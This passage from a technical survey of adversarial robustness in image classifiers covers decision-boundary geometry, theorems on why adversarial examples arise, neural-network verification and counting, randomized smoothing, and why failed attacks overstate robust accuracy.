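
| ℓ2 length | Undefended, first direction | Undefended, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
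|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the undefended network, a change of length 0.5 was enough to cross the decision boundary in each of the first ten directions for every image. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away in all of these directions, not just the nearest one. All the distances are upper bounds because the search is approximate.

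The distance to the boundary grew more slowly than the number of directions, and most of the growth came in the first few directions. To check the space between the directions, Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of them for each image. The distance usually rose smoothly, although for some images the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either of them. They left out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, which in some cases removed up to 60% of the mixtures for the undefended network and 40% for the defended one. The boundary is therefore close in many, but not all, directions within these spaces.

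On MNIST, by contrast, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, and the boundary was often outside the valid range. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or white, so their values can only move toward the opposite extreme.

### Curvature

The curvature of a boundary in one direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. In a space of n features, the boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point. Paiton and colleagues computed these curvatures for 50 CIFAR-10 images and ten adversarial directions per image. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

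Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, more so in adversarial directions than in random ones. The training method affected curvature and distance much more than the network's design did, though the check on a larger network covered only ten images. Computing curvature requires second derivatives, so the researchers trained networks with a smooth activation function.

These results count against a simple version of the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the more robust networks had flatter boundaries. Robustness depends on the boundary's distance from the image, and a flat boundary can still be close, as in any linear classifier with large weights. Flatness mainly affects how easily an attack such as DeepFool, which treats the boundary as flat, can find the nearest error.

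Adversarial training also increased the variety of wrong labels around the image for eight of the ten classes, but for only six classes on the larger network.

### Inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class

The studies so far look outwards from a particular image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead examine all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class k:

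{ x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : pₖ(x) > 0.9 }

If part of this set for "cat" lies within the budget of a dog photograph, that part belongs to the photograph's adversarial set. To sample the set, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They then measure how widely the samples spread, using the participation ratio:

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

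where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th principal direction. If the variances are 4, 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 36/18 = 2. If all n variances are equal, it is n.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. For an undefended ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP gave similar results, and the set of images it matched strongly with a string of random letters was as spread out as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Almost all the samples look like noise to a person.

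Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower ratios, but the most robust ones still had a ratio of about 250. In a few classes, the ratio fell to between 80 and 140, and some samples from these classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. The search also had to move the noise further for networks with lower ratios.

They illustrate the connection with a simple model in which the confident set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space with n. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

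(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and the point cannot get closer in the n − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks. For n = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 if d is small. With the radii used in the paper, the formula gives about 11 if d = n (the paper puts it at about 50).

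Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires lower-dimensional confident sets. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, partly because the participation ratio describes the samples, not the set. A nonempty confident set always has n dimensions, for the same reason as the adversarial set. The samples start as uniform noise, with a ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to pass the threshold, they remain almost uniform noise and the ratio stays near its maximum. The ratio and the distance therefore both largely measure how close random noise is to the set.

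Second, a high ratio doesn't imply a large volume. A cube with sides of length 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions has the maximum ratio but fills only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the unit cube. Third, the threshold of 0.9 is harder to reach for robust networks, whose confidence is typically only 60% to 70% on test images that they classify correctly. Still, an undefended network can be highly confident about noise after a very small change, which is a serious weakness that the robust networks show less.

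### Errors that spread through a high-dimensional space

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) lists two common and compatible explanations for adversarial inputs. One is that networks behave almost linearly near an input, so many small changes add up, as in FGSM. The other is that the input space has many dimensions. In its strongest form, the second explanation implies that the adversarial set is nonempty for almost every input, whatever the classifier.

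The argument relies on a property called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set contains at least half of the probability, then almost all of the probability lies within a distance ε of that set, even when ε is small compared with the width of the space.

Suppose that a classifier takes random strings of 10,000 bits and is wrong on the 1% with the fewest ones. The number of ones has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so the misclassified strings have about 4,883 ones or fewer. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and an attacker can move any of these into the error region by changing at most 117 ones to zeros.

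The same number is enough for every other error region of this size. An isoperimetric inequality states which sets of a given size grow least when they expand by a given distance. On uniform bit strings, these are the sets of all strings within some distance of a single string, and the set with the fewest ones is an example. Any other error region with a probability of 1% therefore grows at least as fast. Diochnos and colleagues use this to show that, for large n, an attacker can raise the error rate from μ to μ′ by flipping about

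√n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

bits, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√n flips, and going from 1% to 99% takes about 2.34√n. A version that holds for every n gives 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little. For n = 10,000 bits and an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs about 117 flips to cause errors on half of the inputs. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises this to only about 238. As n grows, the attacker needs more flips but a smaller share of the bits. At a 1% error rate, the share falls from 1.17% for 10,000 bits to 0.12% for a million.

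This result uses the error-region definition, so it doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors. It also requires every string to be equally likely, and Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that such results don't cover images or voices.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) bounds the distance from noisy images to errors without needing to know how images are distributed. It uses the fact that, under normally distributed noise, half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat boundary) gain the least probability of all equally probable sets when expanded by a given distance. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 of an error in ℓ2 distance. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise itself has a length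 of about 5.5. A classifier can therefore label most noisy copies correctly even though much smaller, deliberately chosen changes to them would cause errors. This bound applies to the noisy copies, not directly to the original image.

### A bound for the unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result for inputs whose features lie between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, measured so that a uniform spread over the cube has a density of 1. Suppose the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified already or has an error within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

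1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.)

The proof has three steps:

1. The part of the cube with other labels fills at least half of it, so its expansion by ε covers almost everything.
2. The inputs that are safe from attack lie in the remaining part, whose volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
3. The class has a density of at most U, so the probability that one of its inputs falls in this part is at most U times the volume.

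If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U = 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of its inputs, regardless of the number of features. This change is small compared with the distance between two random points, which is about 22.6 in a cube with 3,072 features.

The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition and covers every classifier, including the function c that gives the true labels. Applied to c, it shows that almost every input of such a class is within ε of an input with a different true label. The theorem's assumptions must therefore fail for any image task in which changes of up to ε never alter what the image shows, because c is perfectly robust on such a task.

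The bound is weak when the density U is large. If a class is spread evenly over the cube in which each of the 3,072 features lies between 0 and 0.5, then U = 2³⁰⁷². The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points. Even when U = 1, it gives no information for standard ℓ∞ budgets such as 8/255.

Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters more than the dimension. In one test, they enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. If each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block, the number of features quadruples, but a classifier can average each block and classify the result as before. The shortest adversarial perturbation becomes twice as long, and the mean squared change per pixel stays the same.

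### Classes that fill very little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal replied in 2023 that adversarial inputs may be avoidable if the classes are concentrated enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this property localisation, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. A class is localised at rate a if some set contains nearly all of its probability and has a volume of at most

C · exp(−an)

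for some constant C. The class in the smaller cube above is localised, because its volume is 2⁻ⁿ, or exp(−0.69n).

According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, at a rate that depends on the budget. Localisation isn't sufficient, because two localised classes could lie next to each other. A stronger condition, which also requires the classes to be far enough apart, guarantees a robust classifier.

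Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 0.2 in one class and between 0.8 and 1 in the other. A classifier that checks whether the average feature is above 0.5 makes no errors, and an attacker has to shift the average by at least 0.3 to fool it. With n features, that takes an ℓ∞ change of at least 0.3 and an ℓ2 change of at least 0.3√n, which is about 16.6 for 3,072 features. Higher dimension therefore makes this classifier harder to attack under ℓ2 and no easier under ℓ∞.

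Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues looked for localisation in three sets of images: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to identify the generator. They enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with their principal directions and computed the rate −ln(volume)/n. The table gives the average over the classes:

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 96 × 96 |
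|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| Image generators | 1.28 | 2.70 |

A rate of 0.80 with 3,072 features means a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. For a class this small, the Shafahi bound is informative only when the mean squared change per feature exceeds about 0.80/π = 0.25. Even two random images differ by only 1/6 on this measure, and the attacks in the study needed less than 0.001.

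The low volumes are convincing, but the increase with resolution is less so. To compute a volume, the researchers needed more images than features, so they made at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering at least a few hundred originals. That is about ten images per feature at 32 × 32 but barely more than one at 96 × 96. With so few images per feature, the box is too narrow in many directions, so the estimated rate would rise with resolution even if the true rate did not. The researchers describe the variants as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

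Much of the localisation also applies to the images in general. At 32 × 32, the whole generator dataset has a rate of 1.17, close to the class average of 1.28. The study doesn't measure the distance between classes, which it describes as generally intractable for real images.

### Attacks at higher resolution

Localisation rules out the usual proof that attacks must succeed, but it doesn't show that they will fail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore attacked networks trained on the same images at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They combined four network designs with four kinds of training or defence, for a total of 192 networks across the three datasets. For each network, they used PGD to find the smallest mean squared change that made it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

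The table shows the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The ℓ2 lengths follow from the mean squared changes, because the squared length is the mean squared change multiplied by the number of features.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
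| Food | 0.000316 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.000071 | 0.000003 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The researchers conclude that adversarial inputs become easier to construct as the dimension grows, and the mean squared change supports this, falling by a factor of between 6 and 23. But the ℓ2 length of the change rose in all three datasets, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would have found the high-resolution networks harder to fool. The trend in mean squared change still matters because that measure is the better guide to how visible a change is when people view both images at the same size.

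The measured results lie between the predictions of the two simple models from earlier in the section. The number of features grew by a factor of 39. If the necessary ℓ2 length had stayed constant, as in the bound for evenly spread classes, the mean squared change would have fallen by the same factor. If the extra pixels had only repeated existing ones, it wouldn't have fallen.

Targeted attacks followed the same pattern. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the theorem for the cube to show that reaching a chosen class takes only about √(ln(1/V)/π) of extra distance, regardless of n, if the classifier assigns at least a fixed share V of the cube to every class. For V = 0.01, the extra distance is about 1.2. In the experiments, the ratio of the targeted to the untargeted mean squared change fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for the seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for food, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for the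 image generators. The theorem can't explain the two decreases, because it assumes the same bounded density that real images lack.

### What remains unexplained

If the images are too localised for the theorems to apply, the networks may be causing the trend. Some evidence for this comes from untrained networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks with random weights and two output classes. They prove that one gradient step changes the predicted class with a probability of at least 95%. If most features are well away from zero, the step is about √n times shorter than the input.

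A linear classifier with random weights shows why a small change to an input can change its predicted class. Suppose each of the n features is 1 or −1, so that the input has length √n, and each weight is drawn at random with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The output w·x is typically about 1 in size, and the weight vector has length about 1. The distance from the input to the boundary is the first divided by the second, so it is also about 1, while an input with 3,072 features has length 55. The proof for deeper networks shows that the output and the gradient keep roughly these sizes and that the gradient changes little over such a short distance. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that don't widen too much.

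*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial inputs exist for random convolutional networks, including those with the common ReLU activation max(0, t), which isn't smooth. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. It treats the weights as random, not the images, so the result also applies to localised data.

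A random network doesn't classify accurately even before an attack, though, and training can change its decision boundaries a great deal. In Paiton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training moved the boundaries several times further from the image without any change to the network's design. So a network's starting weights may make it vulnerable, but they don't determine how vulnerable it will be after training.

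Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend with resolution comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of images or the networks. The classifier c is robust to changes too small to alter the true label, so the existence theorems cannot explain why the networks fail on those changes. It remains unclear why training doesn't find a classifier closer to c, or why the gap should widen with resolution.

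## Computing or bounding the whole adversarial set

Attacks find members of the adversarial set one at a time. Other methods try to answer a question about the whole set:

- Verification: is the set empty?
- Counting: how much of the perturbation set does it fill?
- Preimage computation: which inputs does it contain?

The preimage of a label is the set of inputs to which the network gives that label. The adversarial set is therefore the part of the perturbation set that lies in the preimages of the wrong labels. With an exact preimage, one could also answer the other two questions.

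Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, measure the size of the set by its violation rate:

VR = size of A(x) / size of P(x)

Size means the number of points if the inputs lie on a finite grid, and volume if they are continuous. The same methods can check other properties, such as whether an aircraft controller ever gives particular advice in a particular situation. Because such controllers have only a few inputs, most counting experiments use them.

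### Why the questions are hard

Most networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, t). Each unit is either on, with output t, or off, with output 0. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units, and a computer can quickly check that pattern for errors, but 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns.

No algorithm can avoid exponential growth in every case unless P = NP, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of x is 1 − x, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ has the value

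y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A clause's value is 0 if all three of its terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. The values of n clauses add up to n only if every clause is true. If a sum of n counts as an error, then finding an adversarial input solves the formula. Guy Katz and colleagues used this construction in 2017 to prove that verification is NP-complete.

The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1. Otherwise, the contradictory formula "a or a or a, and not-a or not-a or not-a" would pass at a = 0.5, where both clauses have the value 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 such formulas, each with up to 100 variables. Its networks have a second output that rules out fractional inputs. Four verifiers solved all 100 formulas, so NP-completeness doesn't make every case of this size difficult.

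In this construction, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one adversarial input, so counting the adversarial inputs also counts the solutions. Marzari and colleagues conclude that counting the adversarial inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. Counting is at least as hard as verification, because the count shows whether the set is empty. Listing the adversarial inputs is #P-hard too, since the list gives the count.

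Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, note that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even a count within a constant factor of the true one unless P = NP. Such a count would be zero exactly when the set is empty, so computing it would also solve the verification problem.

### Counting by repeated splitting

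The exact algorithm in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* uses an existing verifier and treats each region as follows:

1. Search the region for an error. If there is none, the region adds nothing to the count.
2. Search it for an input that isn't an error. If there is none, the whole region counts.
3. If it contains both, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

Suppose the allowed inputs fill the unit square and the classifier is wrong where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. Halving the square along each axis gives four quarters. In three of them, the sum never exceeds 1.5. The top-right quarter contains both errors and correct inputs, so the area of the adversarial set lies between 0 and 0.25.

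Cutting that quarter into four gives squares with sides of 0.25. The square nearest the corner (1, 1) consists entirely of errors, except for a single point where there is a tie. The opposite square contains no errors, and the other two are mixed. The total area of the errors is therefore between 0.0625 and 0.1875. The true value is 0.125, because the errors form a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length 0.5.

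| Rounds of quartering | Mixed squares | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0938 | 0.1563 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.1248 | 0.1252 |

Each round halves the gap between the bounds but doubles the number of mixed squares. Some squares always straddle the diagonal boundary, so the algorithm finishes only if the inputs lie on a grid. In Marzari and colleagues' own example, 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points are violations (87.7%).

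This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With n inputs, halving every side of a box once produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, or about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also propose CountingProVe, a randomised method. It cuts the region in two, keeps one part at random, and repeats this until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count. A given error survives s cuts with probability 1/2ˢ, so multiplying that count by 2ˢ gives the right answer on average. In the unit square, a cut at x₁ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 0 if the left half is kept and 0.25 if the right half is kept. A cut at x₁ = 0.854 leaves half of the errors on each side, so both estimates are 0.125. CountingProVe samples some errors and cuts at their median to get close to this balance.

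The method multiplies each of t estimates by 2^(−β) and takes the smallest result as a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, this bound is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt), which is 1/128 for the experiments' values of β = 0.02 and t = 350. Running the method on the correct inputs gives an upper bound. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for the interval, but that applies to each end separately. The confidence guaranteed for both ends together is only 98.4%.

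| Network | Exact violation rate | Time | CountingProVe interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 64 ReLU units | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| 5 inputs, 64 ReLU units | Not finished | 24 h | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| 10 inputs, 64 ReLU units | Not finished | 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| Aircraft controller, 5 inputs, 300 ReLU units | Not finished | 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

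The last network belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that researchers often use to test verifiers. All of these networks are tiny compared with image classifiers.

### Inner and outer approximations

Boxes fit a slanted boundary poorly. Linear relaxation fits it better by enclosing the network's output between two linear functions. If the input t of a ReLU unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

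αt ≤ max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Applying such bounds layer by layer gives linear functions below and above each output.

Let g(x) be a score that is positive exactly where the classifier is wrong, and suppose that L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) throughout a region. Every point with L(x) > 0 is then an error, so these points form an inner approximation of the adversarial set in the region. Every error has U(x) > 0, so the points with U(x) > 0 form an outer approximation. If U is never positive in the region, the adversarial set there is empty.

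*PREMAP* (2024) approximates the preimage of a label, which is the set of inputs the classifier assigns to that label. The label must score higher than every other class, and each comparison gives one linear condition on the scores. Together, these conditions define a polytope, a shape with flat sides, in the space of scores. *PREMAP* computes one polytope inside the preimage and another that contains it.

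A network with a single ReLU unit can produce the errors in the unit-square example:

g(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5

The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1 over the whole square. The upper bound U(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 0.5 is positive where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, so the outer approximation has an area of 0.5. The inner approximation depends on α. It is empty when α = 0 and exactly the true triangle when α = 1.

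After one split into quarters, the ReLU is always on in the top-right quarter, so both bounds equal g there. In the other quarters, U is never positive. Linear relaxation therefore gives the exact area, 0.125, after one round, while the boxes at that point bound it only between 0 and 0.25.

The bounds are rarely this tight for deep networks, because the gap between them tends to widen from layer to layer. Verifiers narrow the gap by splitting the input region or by treating a ReLU's on and off states as separate cases, a procedure called branch and bound. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) notes that its method, designed for ReLU networks, also extends to other activation functions that linear functions can bound.

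### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best general comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition with the same networks, hardware costs and time limits for every tool. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems by combining linear relaxation with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

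These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | No violation exists | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last row makes verification look more scalable than it is. It covers only 18 problems, and some allowed changes to just one pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 values. The rows for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet make verification look less scalable than it is, because the benchmark excluded images that a basic linear relaxation could verify. The type of network also matters. Vision transformers are hard to verify, so one image-classification benchmark used two small ones, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

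Ladner and colleagues also report results for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be robust and easier to verify. He ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved that one network classifies 35.49% of the images correctly under every allowed change, and it ran out of time on another 1.34%. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%. For a wider network and a budget of 2/255, the range was 60.28% to 74.61%, because the verifier ran out of time on many more images.

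Such ranges are much more informative than the upper estimate that attacks give. But the first network classified only 57.19% of the unaltered images correctly, so it sacrificed a lot of accuracy to be verifiable.

A proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Rounding is also a problem because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the network itself runs in floating point. The two can give different classifications very close to the decision boundary.

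### Preimages with a probabilistic guarantee

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, a method that accepts a small share of wrong points in exchange for speed. It uses the network to label 20,000 random inputs, then trains many small decision trees on them. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sampled point belongs to the preimage.

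A box may look pure only because it contains few samples. RF-ProVe therefore draws n new points from it and discards the box if any of them lies outside the preimage, where

n = ln δ / ln R

If less than a fraction R of the box were in the preimage, the probability that all n points pass would be below Rⁿ = δ. The main experiments use R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, so each box needs 1,379 points. If all of them pass, at least 99.5% of the box is in the preimage, with 99.9% confidence.

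This applies to one box at a time, so some impure boxes may pass if there are many candidates. Keeping the same overall confidence for 1,000 boxes would require δ = 10⁻⁶, which only doubles the number of points per box.

The paper also proves a guarantee on coverage, the share of the preimage that the boxes contain, but at the tree depth used in the experiments, meeting its conditions would take more than 1.4 million training points even for a network with two inputs. The coverage figures below therefore come from a separate estimate using 10,000 random samples. The target was 90% coverage. VCAS is another aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Dubinsrejoin is a control task from reinforcement learning.

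| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrong points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The check with new points matters a lot. Without it, the share of wrong points on Dubinsrejoin rose from 0.3% to 3.43%.

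The largest test used synthetic data with 30 inputs, where coverage stayed above 75% and the share of wrong points stayed below 5%. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues left out image datasets, arguing that regions of pixel space are hard to interpret and that competing methods already struggled with Dubinsrejoin. A more basic obstacle for adversarial images is that some of RF-ProVe's 20,000 random samples have to land in the preimage, so it will return nothing if errors fill only a billionth of the perturbation set.

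### Certifying a radius with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It builds a new classifier G from an existing classifier f. To classify x, G adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature and outputs the label that f gives most often. Suppose f outputs class A with a probability of at least p_A on the noisy copies, and every other class with a probability of at most p_B. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that G outputs A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

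R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. If the only known limit on the other classes is p_B = 1 − p_A, this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the form in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024).

The proof considers the worst classifier f that fits the known probabilities. This classifier assigns A to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Moving x a distance d straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of A to

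Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

which stays above 1/2 until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.32 if f labels 90% of the noisy copies as A, and 0.58 if it labels 99% of them as A. If A is the correct label, G's adversarial set is empty for every ℓ2 budget below this radius. The certificate doesn't cover f itself, which may still have errors much closer to x.

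In practice, p_A is unknown. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which uses one batch of noisy copies to guess the most probable label and a second batch to compute a lower confidence limit for its probability. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the user chooses. The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the label A, then p_A is above 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 4.3σ.

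The formula works for a network of any size, because the network only has to classify the noisy copies. But a large number of features is a problem for ℓ∞ budgets. To cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, the ℓ2 radius must be 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image. With 100,000 copies, a radius of 12.2 requires σ to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range of a pixel, and few classifiers could recognise anything through that much noise.

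### A tiny set can be easy to find

The violation rate is the probability that a uniformly random allowed input causes an error. It is a sensible measure of accidental failures if inputs are uniformly distributed in practice, but not of vulnerability to attack, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

If a linear classifier has 3,072 equally weighted features, and an error requires half of the largest score change possible under an ℓ∞ budget, then the adversarial set fills less than 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ of the perturbation set. Random sampling would in practice never find a member, but FGSM finds one in a single step because it moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that pushes the score toward an error.

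The ACAS Xu network in the earlier table has a violation rate of at least 2.35%, so an attacker would need at most about 43 random inputs on average to find a violation. α,β-CROWN found one in about 8 seconds, while CountingProVe took four hours to estimate the rate. On another ACAS Xu network, α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that there was no violation, while CountingProVe could only place the rate between 0% and 2.54%. When even one error is unacceptable, verification gives a more useful answer, often in less time.

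Small adversarial sets can also matter without a deliberate attack. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studied thousands of trained agents, including some that steer robots. In some cases, the adversarial inputs were concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss, but they still had a major effect on safety.

Knowing where the errors lie is most useful for repairing a network. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro et al., 2026) trains networks to mark the states from which a control system can stay safe. A method based on RF-ProVe maps the regions where the network is wrong, individual points from those regions are checked, and the network is retrained on the confirmed errors. On every benchmark, final verification was faster than after training on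 errors found by PGD, which searches only near its current point. A verifier still has to prove that no errors remain, because the map may miss some.

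## Why a failed attack does not show robustness

Verification can prove that an adversarial set is empty, but researchers evaluate the robustness of most large networks by attacking them. A successful attack finds a member of the set, while a failed attack means either that the set is empty or that the search missed its members.

Attacks can therefore overstate robust accuracy but not understate it. Of n test inputs, let N be those with a nonempty adversarial set, and M those on which the attack succeeds. If every success is genuine, M is part of N, so

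measured robust accuracy = 1 − |M|/n ≥ 1 − |N|/n = true robust accuracy

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of the test images. The true robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 60%, because the attack's results don't show how many errors it missed. If the attack finds an error in 90% of the cases where one exists, then about 44% of the images are vulnerable and the robust accuracy is about 56%. If it finds an error in only half of those cases, the robust accuracy is 20%.

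A second attack can find adversarial inputs that the first one missed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares its new attack, which changes only a few pixels, with the established attack sAA. Across 13 CIFAR-10 settings, the new attack succeeded on 455 images that sAA missed, and sAA succeeded on 263 that the new attack missed. Using either attack alone would have overstated robustness, and there may be other adversarial inputs that both missed.

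### Multiplying the logits by 1,000

A trivial change to a classifier can stop some attacks without removing a single adversarial input. Suppose an image has logits (2, 1, 0), class 1 is correct, and the attacker may change one pixel by up to 0.2. Brightening it by δ changes the logits to

(2 − 5δ, 1 + 5δ, 0)

We count a tie as an error, so the adversarial set runs from δ = 0.1, where classes 1 and 2 tie, to 0.2. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 keeps the order of the classes the same for every input, so the predicted labels, the adversarial set and the true robust accuracy don't change.

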